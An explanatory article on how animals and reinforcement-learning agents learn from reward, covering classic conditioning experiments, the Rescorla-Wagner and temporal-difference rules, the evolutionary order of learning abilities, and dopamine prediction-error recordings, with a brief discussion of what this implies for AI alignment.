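# Reward learning in animal brains and in artificial agents: what evolution suggests about how values are learned

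## Reward, value and learning by trial and error

Reward learning is learning from how well things turn out. An animal that finds food after some act tends to repeat the act, and one that gets hurt tends to avoid whatever came before the pain. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the end of the nineteenth century. In the 1980s computer scientists turned the psychologists' theories into algorithms for training machines, and the field that grew out of this work is called reinforcement learning.

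The common ancestry has prompted an argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Animals got many of their values through reward, and engineers also train many artificial agents with reward, so animals may be a guide to what those agents will come to care about. Judging this argument takes some psychology, some computer science, and care with the word "value", which writers in both fields use for two different things.

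### Cues and actions

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov measured learning by counting drops of a dog's saliva, which he collected after a small operation moved the opening of its salivary duct to the outside of its cheek. Every dog salivates from birth within a second or two of getting food in its mouth. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a dog that also salivated at the beat of a metronome that had become a signal for food. Saliva started after nine seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where its food usually appeared and licked its lips.

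Dogs even have to learn to salivate at the sight of food. Another researcher, Zitovich, raised puppies on nothing but milk. When he showed them bread and meat at a few months old, they did not salivate. They began to salivate at the sight or smell of these foods only after eating them several times.

This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which a cue comes to trigger a response because it predicts an outcome. Nothing the dog does affects whether the food arrives. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) lists some regularities that followed from Pavlov's work. If the cue keeps coming without the food, the response fades. A new cue that regularly accompanies the metronome can also come to trigger the response, even though food has never followed the new cue.

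In instrumental conditioning, by contrast, the outcome depends on what the animal does. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut hungry cats in small barred boxes with food outside. In one box, pulling a wire loop opened the door. A cat new to the box would squeeze at the gaps, bite the bars and claw at anything loose until it happened to catch the loop. One cat's first four escapes took 160, 30, 90 and 60 seconds, and its last four, out of 24, took 8, 6, 6 and 7. Thorndike saw no sign that the cats understood the mechanism. He thought that success strengthened the movement that had led to it and that the useless movements died out. In another box, there was no mechanism to understand, because Thorndike himself opened the way out whenever the cat licked itself. Before long, cats began licking themselves as soon as he put them in.

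Thorndike generalised his observations into the law of effect, which holds that actions that lead to good outcomes become more likely and actions that lead to bad ones become less likely. Dudhabhate and Costa treat this law as the foundation of reinforcement learning.

### Blocking

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, showed that an animal does not necessarily connect a cue with an outcome just because the two occur close together. For some decades, occurring close together had seemed to be enough.

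Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food at a steady rate. Occasionally, a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin counted the presses during the cue and in the three minutes before it, then divided the first count by the total. This ratio is .50 when the cue has no effect and falls towards zero as the rat learns to fear the cue.

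Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, gave one group of rats 16 pairings of noise with shock, then eight pairings of noise and light together with shock. A comparison group had only the eight joint pairings. He then tested both groups with the light alone, using a measure on which lower scores mean more fear. The comparison group scored .05, which is close to complete fear. The group with the earlier noise training scored .45, about the same as rats that had never had the light paired with shock (.44), so learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

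Kamin's rats noticed the light, at least on the first joint trial. The median score across 153 pretrained rats rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 when the light was added, so the light had disturbed them. This ruled out his first guess, that they were too taken up with the noise to notice it. He came to think that the rats learned nothing about the light because they already expected the shock, and that learning requires surprise. If so, a surprising shock should undo the block. When he quadrupled the current as he introduced the light, the score on the light alone did fall, to .14. Rats that had received the strong shock from the outset still showed a block, at .36, so the change in the shock's strength can account for the result, but the strength alone cannot.

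Researchers disagree about how reliably blocking occurs. *Selectivity in associative learning* cites replications with rewards, punishments, tastes, spatial tasks and human judgements of cause, but Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to find it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that their choice of stimuli, repeated tests and reliance on a single control procedure may have hidden the effect. Kamin himself found only partial blocking when he shortened the noise training, so the effect depended on the procedure even in his own experiments. Even if blocking is unreliable, a single well-established case is enough to show that pairing alone does not produce learning.

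### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In the early 1970s Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, two psychologists at Yale, put the idea of surprise into a formula:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a cue, meaning how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. λ is the size of the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, which is the animal's total prediction. The term in brackets, λ − ΣV, is therefore the prediction error, what happened minus what the animal expected. The learning rates α, for the cue, and β, for the outcome, set how much of the error the animal corrects on each trial.

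Earlier theorists had used nearly the same formula, but with a separate error for each cue. Sharp, who joined Wagner's laboratory in 1977, writes in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) that the decisive step was to compute a single error from all the cues together.

Kamin's experiment shows why that matters. Suppose the shock has a value of 1 and the product of the two learning rates is 0.3. On the first trial, the noise gains 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3 in strength. On the second, it gains 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21, which brings it to 0.51, and after 16 trials it reaches 0.997. The light is then added, with a strength of zero. The two cues together already predict 0.997 of the shock, so the light gains only 0.3 × 0.003, or about 0.001, on its first trial. Without the earlier noise training, both cues start at zero, each gains 0.3 on the first trial, and each eventually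 predicts half of the shock.

| Training before the light appears | Strength of noise | Error on first joint trial | Strength of light after eight joint trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 noise trials, same shock afterwards | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 noise trials, then a shock that counts as 2 | 0.997 | 1.003 | 0.50 |

The three rows correspond to Kamin's scores of .45, .05 and .14. The rule separates the blocked group from the other two, but it cannot predict the scores themselves because it does not convert strengths into numbers of bar presses.

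It also led to a counterintuitive prediction. If an animal learns two cues separately until each predicts the whole outcome, and the cues are then presented together with the usual outcome, the animal expects twice the outcome it gets. The error is negative, so both cues should lose strength even though the outcome follows them every time. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* recounts that Rescorla tested this and found the loss.

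Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the rule's gaps were apparent from the start. The rule does not explain why an animal learns more slowly about a cue it has already met many times with no consequence. It also treats a trial as a single event, ignoring the order of what happens within it. Temporal-difference learning, the algorithm Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, extends the rule to events that unfold in time.

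### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

Sutton and Barto also wrote a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and most of its vocabulary can be applied to Thorndike's cat. The cat is the agent. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as facing the loop inside the closed box. An action is something it can do there, such as clawing the loop or squeezing at the bars. The policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. At first the cat's policy spreads its efforts over everything in reach, but by the twentieth trial it gives nearly all of the probability to clawing the loop.

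The reward function assigns a reward to each situation. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal of how good the present outcome is, though psychologists often use the word for the food an animal receives. An animal's brain or a machine's program produces this signal. The same outcome can produce different rewards at different times. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives the example of water, which is worth more to an animal when it is thirsty.

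Finally, the value estimate is the agent's prediction of the reward still to come from a state or an action. Clawing a loop doesn't itself feed an animal, but the action gets a high estimate because food tends to follow.

An agent can estimate the value of its actions in two ways. In model-free learning, it keeps a running record of how much reward each action has brought in each state, without representing what the action leads to. In model-based learning, it learns what each action leads to and works out the consequences before it chooses. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes a model-based agent that has learned that an action leads to a particular state 40 per cent of the time, and that reaching this state brings a reward of 10. If the other possible results bring nothing, the agent can calculate that the action is worth 4, even if it has never tried it. A model-free agent would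 have to try the action many times and average the results.

The calculation takes effort. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade-off with model-free learning, which is fast because the learner only looks up a stored number. When the world changes, though, that number stays wrong until the learner experiences the new consequences. A commuter who stops at the same coffee shop every morning can do so without thinking. On a day when the shop is closed, a record of how pleasant the stop has been doesn't help, and the commuter needs some idea of where else to get coffee.

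Animals can learn what leads to what without reward. The psychologist Edward Tolman and others found that animals learn the layout of a place while exploring it unrewarded, and use that knowledge later when a reward is available. But the two kinds of learning are harder to tell apart from behaviour than their definitions suggest. *What can associative learning do for planning?* argues that an animal that doesn't imagine the future can still behave as if it were planning, using stored values alone. It might, for example, pick up a tool now to get food later.

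### Two meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward. In ordinary speech, and in much of the writing on alignment, a value is something an agent pursues or avoids. The second kind may also be learned, in which case it can be called a "learned value". The two often go together, because an agent that chooses by its estimates will pursue whatever it predicts will bring high reward, but they can also differ.

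Many systems estimate value and choose actions in separate parts. Agüera y Arcas, in *What Is Intelligence?*, describes the common design in which one network, the critic, estimates future reward, while another, the actor, chooses what to do and learns from the critic's estimates. If an engineer deleted the critic after training, the system would contain no value estimates, but the actor would choose exactly as before and still pursue whatever its training had led it to pursue. A critic used alone to evaluate another player's games would estimate value without pursuing anything.

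So an algorithm can learn values in the first sense by construction, but that leaves open whether it learns them in the second. Even a full record of an agent's estimates would not always show what the agent is after. The cat that licks itself to get out may have come to want the food, the open door or the licking itself, and we can't tell which from its escape times.

### Selection and lifetime learning

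Pavlov remarked that inborn reflexes could be called "species reflexes" and conditioned ones "individual reflexes". Inborn reflexes are common to the whole species because they evolved over many generations, while conditioned reflexes vary from one animal to the next because each animal learns them within its own lifetime.

Natural selection works over generations. Inherited traits that help animals leave more offspring spread because the offspring inherit them. No individual learns anything in this process, and an animal's brain receives no signal of how many descendants it will have. Learning within a lifetime changes one animal's brain through signals that the brain itself produces, and its offspring do not inherit the changes. Selection had given the milk-fed puppies the reflex to salivate at food in the mouth, but they had to learn that bread is food.

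Evolution and reward learning are easy to confuse because both produce variations and keep the ones that work. Alignment researchers disagree about which of the two AI training resembles.

### The argument from evolution

With these terms in place the argument can stand in four lines:

1. Learning from reward came first, long before any animal could plan or speak.
2. Evolution built the later abilities on top of it.
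3. Engineers train artificial agents in a similar way, with rewards and prediction errors.
4. Therefore artificial agents will come to value things in a similar way to animals.

Agüera y Arcas comes close to the first two premises. He dates the start of behavioural learning to the first animals with anything like a brain, and suggests that vertebrates turned dopamine, an old chemical signal for nearby food, into something like the error signal of temporal-difference learning. He also warns against concluding that brains run that algorithm. Pavlovian conditioning occurs in many groups of vertebrates and invertebrates, but *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* notes that it is largely unknown whether they all learn by the same rules.

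History supports the third premise, since the algorithms came out of animal psychology. But animals and machines can share a learning rule and still be trained differently, because an animal inherits its reward function, whereas a machine's comes from its designers.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. It follows only if we also assume that the learning rule mostly determines what an agent comes to value, and that the reward function, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge matter less. Cats and sheep may well learn by much the same rule, yet cats come to seek out mice and sheep come to seek out grass.

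Some researchers find the argument hopeful, because most people grow up to care about others through a process like this. Others find it alarming, because natural selection favoured traits that led to the most offspring but produced animals that seek sweetness and comfort for their own sake. Still others think it shows little, because artificial agents differ from animals in too many important ways.

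## The order in which forms of learning evolved

The argument from evolution starts from the claim that animals learned from reward long before any of them could plan or speak. The claim is well supported for speech, since other primates have failed to learn anything like human language despite many attempts to teach them. It is harder to check for planning. Learning leaves no fossils, so biologists must infer what extinct animals could do from what their living relatives can do.

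### Working back from living animals

If nearly all the living descendants of an ancestor share an ability, the ancestor probably had it too, because one origin is a simpler explanation than many separate ones. Max Bennett, an independent researcher, uses a version of this reasoning in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021). Before concluding that an ability arose in the first vertebrates, he checks that a wide range of living vertebrates have it, including fish and others whose lineages split off early, and that it depends on the same brain structures in all of them. He also checks that invertebrates either lack the ability or achieve it by other means, and considers whether it would have been useful to the first vertebrates in their environment.

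The main hazard is convergent evolution, in which lineages evolve the same ability independently. Birds and bats both fly with modified front legs. Their common ancestor had front legs but did not fly. Most of its other descendants have no wings, and it is more likely that two lineages gained wings than that all the others lost them. Biologists can also check the fossil record for wings. Fossils reveal much less about brains, so a biologist who finds the same ability in two distantly related animals has to compare how their brains produce it.

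The method also relies on negative results, which are hard to interpret. An animal that fails a learning test may lack the ability, or the experimenter may have chosen a cue that isn't relevant to it.

### Bennett's five steps

In *Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett (2021) applies the method to the line of descent from the first animals with brains to humans. He calls the result a first approximation. It covers only the human line, so when he says that an ability arose in early mammals, he does not mean that only mammals have it.

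| Where the ability arose | What was new | Change in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Early bilaterians | Steering towards good stimuli and away from bad ones | The first brain |
| Early vertebrates | Model-free reinforcement learning | Pallium, basal ganglia, tectum and cerebellum |
| Early mammals | Simulating actions before taking them | Neocortex |
| Early primates | Modelling minds, their own and those of others | New prefrontal areas and areas that combine the senses |
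| Early humans | Language and music | New connections between existing areas |

Bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, include worms, insects and vertebrates but not jellyfish or sea anemones. The tiny worm *C. elegans* illustrates what Bennett means by steering. Its sensory neurons already sort what they detect into good and bad. The smell of food attracts a hungry worm but often has no effect on a full one. The worm avoids copper, but it will cross a copper barrier to reach food if the smell is strong enough relative to the copper. Simple associations could then adjust the sorting. For example, an animal that felt pain whenever it was in the light would come to avoid light.

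The vertebrate step matters most for reward learning. Bennett ties it to four structures. The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, represented places and recognised patterns of cues. The basal ganglia, deeper in the forebrain, learned which sequences of places and cues tended to end in a release of dopamine. The tectum, in the midbrain, directed movement towards a chosen location, and the cerebellum helped with timing. The hypothalamus was older, and its neurons, which had long responded to good and bad stimuli, now raised or lowered the activity of the dopamine neurons.

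In this account, dopamine at first signalled only that something good was nearby. The basal ganglia then began to use their own predictions to inhibit the dopamine neurons, so food that the animal expected no longer triggered a release. Dopamine now signalled a prediction error, the part of the reward that the animal had not expected.

The main evidence that these structures evolved so early comes from the lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split from that of other vertebrates very early. Its brain has the same general layout, and Bennett cites work by Grillner and Robertson on the wiring of its basal ganglia, which fits the actor-critic design. That wiring could carry an error signal, but a recording of one would be stronger evidence. The fish recordings Bennett cites come from zebrafish and other bony fish, whose lineage split off later than the lamprey's.

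### Why a map is not yet a plan

Fish remember locations in three dimensions and can find their way to a familiar place from a new starting point. Because this takes some kind of model of space, some researchers count it as model-based learning. Bennett disagrees, because in his view an animal plans only if it uses the model to run through possible actions before it acts.

He describes how a fish could use a map without planning. Suppose it has learned that when it is at a certain rock (the state), heading for a certain patch of weed (the action) brings a reward. If a current pushes the fish off course, it can use its map to find a new bearing to the weed and correct its path without imagining the trip. Similarly, he argues that stored values are enough to explain why animals stop working for a food once they have had their fill of it, if hunger is part of the state.

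This distinction is useful, but it makes the order of the steps hard to test by watching animals. If a fish can find new routes and respond to its own hunger without planning, it is unclear what behaviour would convince a sceptic that it plans.

"Reward learning came first" can mean that animals formed associations before they had brains, that they learned from prediction errors before vertebrates evolved, or that model-free learning evolved before model-based learning. People who are convinced of one of these claims tend to become confident in the others too, though the evidence for each is quite different.

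### Association before brains

Bennett places the origin of associative learning in early bilaterians. Cnidarians, the group that includes sea anemones, jellyfish and corals, have neurons but no central brain, and their line separated from the bilaterians more than 650 million years ago, according to *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*. In 2021 Bennett knew of only one report of associative learning in a cnidarian, in which a sea anemone contracted its tentacles in response to a light that predicted a shock. He noted that nobody had replicated the result and concluded that cnidarians do not learn by association.

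Two experiments published in 2023 challenge that conclusion. In the first, reported in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023) paired light with a weak electric shock. *Nematostella* is a small sea anemone that has no eyes but responds to light. A shock of about six volts makes it pull in its tentacles and the mouth end of its body. The animals received 20 pairings over 50 minutes. Ten minutes later, the researchers switched on the light alone for a minute and counted how many animals retracted.

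| Group (36 animals each) | Share that retracted at the light |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |

The most important control is the group that received light and shock at different times. If repeated shocks had merely made the anemones jumpy, this group should have retracted about as often as the paired group. The people scoring the videos did not know which group they were watching. In a larger comparison, with more than 80 animals in each group, software measured body length and counted a retraction only if the animal shortened by more than a tenth. The effect was smaller by this stricter measure but still clear, with 49 per cent of the paired group retracting against 24 per cent of the unpaired group.

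The second experiment used the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, which is about the size of a fingernail and hunts among mangrove roots. It judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. In murky water it misjudges the distance, because even a near root looks faint. Jan Bielecki of Kiel University and his colleagues tested whether the animal could learn that faint objects may be close.

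*These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*, in Science News, describes an experiment in which researchers put 12 jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall and filmed them for about seven minutes. At first the animals swam into the wall, apparently mistaking the grey stripes for distant roots. Between the first couple of minutes and the last, their average distance from the wall rose from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres, and their collisions fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute.

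*Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain* (Freethink) describes two comparison tanks. Jellyfish kept clear of the wall in the tank with bold black and white stripes but kept bumping into it in the plain grey one. The result in the grey tank suggests that collisions alone are not enough for a jellyfish to learn to stay away, and that it also needs something to see.

The team then looked for where the learning happens. A box jellyfish has four rhopalia, small knobs hanging from its bell, each with six eyes and about a thousand neurons. The researchers cut some off and placed them in front of a screen showing pale grey bars, which the rhopalia ignored at first. They then paired each bar with a weak electric pulse, a stand-in for a collision. After a few minutes of this, the rhopalia began to respond to the bars with the signal that normally accompanies a swerve. *Box jellyfish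 show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, in Advanced Science News, reports that the rhopalia became no more responsive than usual when the bars and pulses came separately.

A commentary published with the study, *Associative learning* (2023), treats the result as the first convincing case of instrumental conditioning in a cnidarian. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he would like the result to be true, but that there were few jellyfish and their performance varied a lot. The tests on isolated rhopalia partly address this concern because they show the same effect in a different kind of experiment. A replication with more than the original 12 animals would still help settle the question.

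If both results hold up, the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians may have learned by association, or the two lines may have evolved this ability separately. Sea anemones and box jellyfish are very different cnidarians, which favors a common origin. But biologists generally agree that the eyes of box jellyfish evolved independently of those of other animals, so learning that works through those eyes could be as recent as the eyes themselves. Botton-Amiot and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They point out that the molecules behind associative learning are much the same across bilaterians, and that nobody yet knows whether cnidarians use them. Researchers disagree about whether dopamine and serotonin play any such role in cnidarians.

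Living anemones have also had as long to evolve as humans have, so if an anemone learns, its distant ancestors may or may not have done so too. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) argues that nerve nets, the loose meshes of neurons found in cnidarians and several other groups, are often highly evolved rather than leftovers from an earlier stage. The anemone *Nematostella* has at least 18 types of neuron, and some cnidarians have clusters and bundles of neurons that look like partial centralisation.

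Meanwhile, some of the evidence from bilaterians has weakened. Planarian flatworms, whose simple brains may resemble those of the first bilaterians, were often used in learning research from the 1950s. One review counted 36 successful attempts to condition them with light and shock and seven failures. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) recreated the most carefully controlled of the old experiments. In the original, published in 1967, the worms responded about 1.4 more times in each successive block of training, but the 12 worms in the new version showed no increase. A modern procedure with 42 worms also failed, as did tests with ultraviolet light, to which the worms are very sensitive. Tracking the worms' shapes with software revealed no learning either.

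The researchers suspect that the worms have changed since the 1960s or that the old reports left out an important detail. Bennett uses flatworms as one of his early-branching examples, but he also cites nematode worms and molluscs, so his claim that bilaterians have long learned by association still has support. The failure shows that a negative result is weak evidence that an animal can't learn, since flatworms would look less capable than sea anemones if these were the only tests.

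Some biologists would date associative learning even earlier. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* claims ample evidence of it in bacteria, fungi and plants, which have no neurons. But Botton-Amiot and colleagues describe the evidence for single cells as debated.

Associative learning probably evolved before brains, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that reward learning did too. An anemone can learn to retract at a light by strengthening the link between the light and a reflex it already has. It does not need a signal of how good things are or an estimate of what is to come. The jellyfish comes closer to reward learning because it changes its behavior based on the results of its actions, but it might only be correcting how it judges distance.

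### Prediction errors before vertebrates

Bennett accepts that invertebrates, including honeybees, molluscs and flatworms, show blocking, and that the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes their learning quite well. But he claims that a simpler mechanism produces it.

Bennett's example is a circuit from the sea slug *Aplysia*. When a cue comes just before a shock, the neurons that detect the cue strengthen their connections to a second set of neurons, which release the chemicals that drive learning. After that, the cue alone can activate this second set. Bennett adds that these neurons tire after firing at the cue, so they barely respond to the shock that follows. If a new cue is added at this stage, the shock no longer triggers the burst of activity needed for learning, so the animal learns little about the new cue. This looks like learning from surprise, though nothing in the circuit compares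 a prediction with an outcome.

When a predicted shock fails to arrive, an animal with a true prediction error should register that things went better than expected, while the tiring circuit should not respond.

Experimenters can test for this with an animal that has learned that a light means a shock. They let it prevent the shock by some action, such as moving to one side of the cage, but leave the light on. If the light went off, the animal might repeat the action just to get rid of the light. With the light still on, only the absence of the shock can reinforce the action. Bennett reports that dogs, mice and fish learn the action in this test, while crabs, ants and honeybees do not.

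He connects the failure to a poor sense of time. To notice that something has not happened, an animal must know when it was due. Goldfish that have learned the interval between a cue and a shock speed up just before the shock. Honeybees could not distinguish intervals of 15, 30, 60 and 120 seconds. One study reported that bees can time events, but critics object that it gave only group averages.

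Experiments on crickets complicate this division. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* reports that crickets, too, show blocking. The researchers then gave crickets a drug that interferes with octopamine, a chemical that carries the signal of reward in these insects, and paired a cue with water. As expected, the crickets showed no sign of having learned. But once the drug had worn off, they also failed to learn the same cue in ordinary training. The researchers call this auto-blocking. They think the crickets had come to predict the water while the drug kept them from learning to respond, so the water was no longer a surprise in the later training.

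That result rules out the idea that crickets ignore a second cue, because there was no second cue. But it may not rule out Bennett's circuit. If the cue could still strengthen its connections to the octopamine neurons despite the drug, those neurons could be fatigued by the time the water came.

Crickets also show the loss of response that Rescorla found when he presented two fully trained cues together, and this is harder for Bennett to explain. The crickets learned an odour and a visual pattern separately, then got both together with the usual amount of water. Afterwards they responded less to the odour. A neuron that merely tires can explain why an animal stops learning, but not why it responds less to a cue it has already learned. The crickets seem to have registered that they got less water than they expected. Part of the response came back after a day, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule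 does not predict, so that rule is also incomplete.

So the general claim that invertebrates lack negative prediction errors looks wrong. Insects may still be worse than fish at learning when an expected event doesn't happen, and the avoidance tests that Bennett cites are some evidence for this. But in those tests an insect has to discover an action that prevents a shock, and it could fail to do so for reasons unrelated to prediction errors.

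Prediction errors may be older than vertebrates, but crickets are weak evidence of how the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates learned. Much of what insects can learn depends on their mushroom bodies, which resemble the vertebrate pallium in some ways. Some researchers think the two share an origin. Bennett thinks they more likely evolved separately, because nematodes, flatworms and molluscs have nothing like them.

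If he is right, insects and vertebrates evolved learning from error independently. This would weaken the claim that such learning is ancient, but it would support the broader argument, because a rule that evolved twice, and that computer scientists later found useful, is more likely to be a good general solution than an accident of our ancestry. The effects that experimenters look for do not require a brain. Bennett cites experiments in which a rat's spinal cord, cut off from its brain, showed effects similar to blocking.

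### Model-free learning before model-based learning

The best evidence of planning in non-human animals comes from rats at a junction in a maze. A rat sometimes stops there and turns its head back and forth between the options. It does this while still learning the maze, when the options are close in value, or when the rewards have changed. The rat stops doing this once a simple habit, such as always turning left, is good enough.

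Researchers have recorded during these pauses from place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. While the rat stands still, the cells for the places ahead fire in order, first along one route and then along the other. In the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, cells that respond to real rewards also become active, in proportion to the reward at the end of each route. The rat appears to consider each route in turn and evaluate where it leads.

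Rats also seem to consider options they have already turned down. In one experiment, a rat could wait for a better meal or take a worse one quickly, and it could not go back. Rats that chose badly tended to look back at the option they had passed up, and brain cells that represented that option became active. The stronger this activity, the more likely the rat was to wait the next time, which suggests that the activity is more than idle replay.

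Bennett concludes that the ability to plan arose in early mammals, because rodents, monkeys and humans all show it and it depends partly on the neocortex, which only mammals have. Rats with damage to the front part of the cortex can still find their way around a familiar pool, but they do badly when they start from a completely new point. Bennett suggests that early mammals needed to plan because they were probably small, nocturnal and at home in trees, where choosing the wrong branch is hard to undo. In computer models, planning helps a lot on land but very little underwater, where an animal cannot see far enough ahead.

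There is much less evidence that other animals lack the ability. In *Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett writes that fish do not pause and look back and forth as rats do. In his other paper of that year, he writes that he knows of no published test of this in non-mammals, and he therefore calls the hypothesis tentative. Readers can easily miss this caution when the five steps appear as a neat sequence.

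Some of Bennett's own examples from fish are also hard to explain as purely model-free learning. A fish that has explored a maze with no food in it can take the correct route to a goal the first time it sees one there. A purely model-free learner would have needed rewards to build up the value of each step, and the fish had received none. Fish can also take a route that first leads them away from the goal and out of sight of it, which they would not do if they simply headed towards the goal. These fish have at least learned what leads to what, which is half of model-based learning. Whether they can also do the other half, working out consequences in advance, is an open question. Bennett also cites evidence that fish cannot immediately update the value of a place when its reward changes, and notes that mammals are substantially better at finding their way around barriers.

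The evidence for planning is stronger in birds. Some plan their foraging routes ahead of time, and some evidence suggests that birds can act on a need they do not yet feel. Bennett thinks birds evolved these abilities separately, since their brains have changed a great deal since their last common ancestor with mammals. He may be right, but hardly anyone has looked for the same behaviour in lizards or turtles, and finding it would place the origin of planning well before mammals. However, stored values alone can produce behaviour that looks like planning, and it is hard to tell the difference in a bird without brain recordings like those from rats.

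Researchers still disagree about whether insects have mental maps. An ant that has learned one route out to food and a different one home gets lost if an experimenter puts it on the outbound route when it is trying to go home. If it had a map, it would turn round. A honeybee that has learned to push a cap in the middle of a plate will follow the cap if it is moved to the edge, rather than look in the middle. Some researchers report map-like memories in honeybees, but critics think the bees are keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. None of this is evidence that insects simulate their options.

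Model-free learning probably came first, partly because simulating an outcome is of little use to an animal that can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. But nobody can say confidently how much later model-based learning evolved. The gap may have lasted from the first vertebrates to the first mammals, as Bennett supposes, or early vertebrates may already have had a modest ability to predict the results of their actions.

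### Does older mean more basic?

Even if this order is right, the older mechanism may not control what animals do now. Bennett uses a framework from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who distinguished a behaviour's history from its present function and the mechanism that produces it. For example, knowing that birds' wings evolved from legs tells us little about how birds fly.

Bennett does have a reason to think the history matters more in this case. He argues that simulation in mammals had to work with the basal ganglia they had inherited, just as television had to work with the voltage already in people's houses. When a rat imagines a route, the basal ganglia evaluate the imagined outcome much as they would a real one. The recordings from the ventral striatum support this, since the same cells respond to both. If so, planning gave mammals new ways to get what they wanted but did not give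 them a new standard for valuing outcomes.

In one study, squirrel monkeys that were not thirsty took future thirst into account, but rats that were also not thirsty did not. Bennett knows of no other such test in non-primate mammals, so the contrast may not hold for mammals in general. He explains it by proposing that primates have a newer network that predicts the desires an older network will produce in a situation that has not arisen yet. A monkey with such a network can act against its present feelings, but it does so to satisfy a thirst that the older network will produce later.

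## The teaching signal in brains and in machines

In Bennett's account of the first vertebrates, dopamine came to signal the part of a reward that the animal had not expected. The idea dates from the 1990s, when neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired much as temporal-difference learning predicts. This match is probably the best evidence that animals and artificial agents learn from reward in the same way, but it has recently faced serious challenges.

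### The temporal-difference error

The Rescorla-Wagner rule compares the prediction with the outcome once per trial. Temporal-difference learning makes a comparison at every step and can use a later prediction to correct an earlier one before any outcome arrives. For example, someone who expects to be home by six but hears at five that the train is late can revise the estimate before getting home.

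At each step the algorithm calculates an error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Here r is the reward that arrives during the step, and V is the value estimate of a state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms give what the present state turned out to be worth, judging by the reward just received and the estimate for what comes next. The last term is what the agent had thought it was worth. The algorithm then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

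V(present state) ← V(present state) + αδ

As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, α is the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light (the cue), waits a moment (the delay) and gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, so that a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. All the estimates start at zero, and the estimate for the state after the juice stays at zero because no more reward follows.

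On the first trial, the step from cue to delay brings no reward and no change in expected reward, so the error is 0 and the cue's estimate stays at 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the delay's estimate to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the cue's estimate to 0.25. The juice is now half expected, so its error is only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

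| Trial | Error from cue to delay | Error at the juice | Cue's estimate afterwards | Delay's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

With more trials, both estimates approach 1 and both of these errors approach zero. The error that used to occur at the juice now occurs at the light, because the monkey cannot tell when it will come on. The monkey's estimate is therefore near zero during the waiting period and jumps to about 1 when the light appears.

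If the juice fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the delay's estimate falls to about 0.44. The cue's estimate still rises on this trial, to about 0.69, because the algorithm updates it before the juice is due. It falls on the fifth trial, when the cue leads to a delay whose estimate has halved.

The rule also explains Pavlov's observation that a new cue paired with the metronome can come to trigger salivation, even though food never follows the new cue. If the new cue comes first, it leads to a state with a high estimate, which is enough to produce a positive error. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect because it updates estimates only from outcomes.

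### Recordings from monkeys

In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role*, the neuroscientist Ali Mohebi recalls that the first researchers to record from dopamine neurons in monkeys, in the 1980s, expected signals related to movement, because a shortage of dopamine causes the motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease. But when a monkey reached for a piece of apple, the neurons became active after the movement.

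In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, which matched more than a decade of such recordings to temporal-difference learning. When a macaque got unexpected juice, its dopamine neurons fired a burst. Once it had learned that a cue meant juice, they fired at the cue and did not react to the juice. If the juice did not come, they fired less than usual when it was due. These three responses correspond to the worked example's error of 1 on the first trial, the error at the light after training, and the negative error on the trial without juice.

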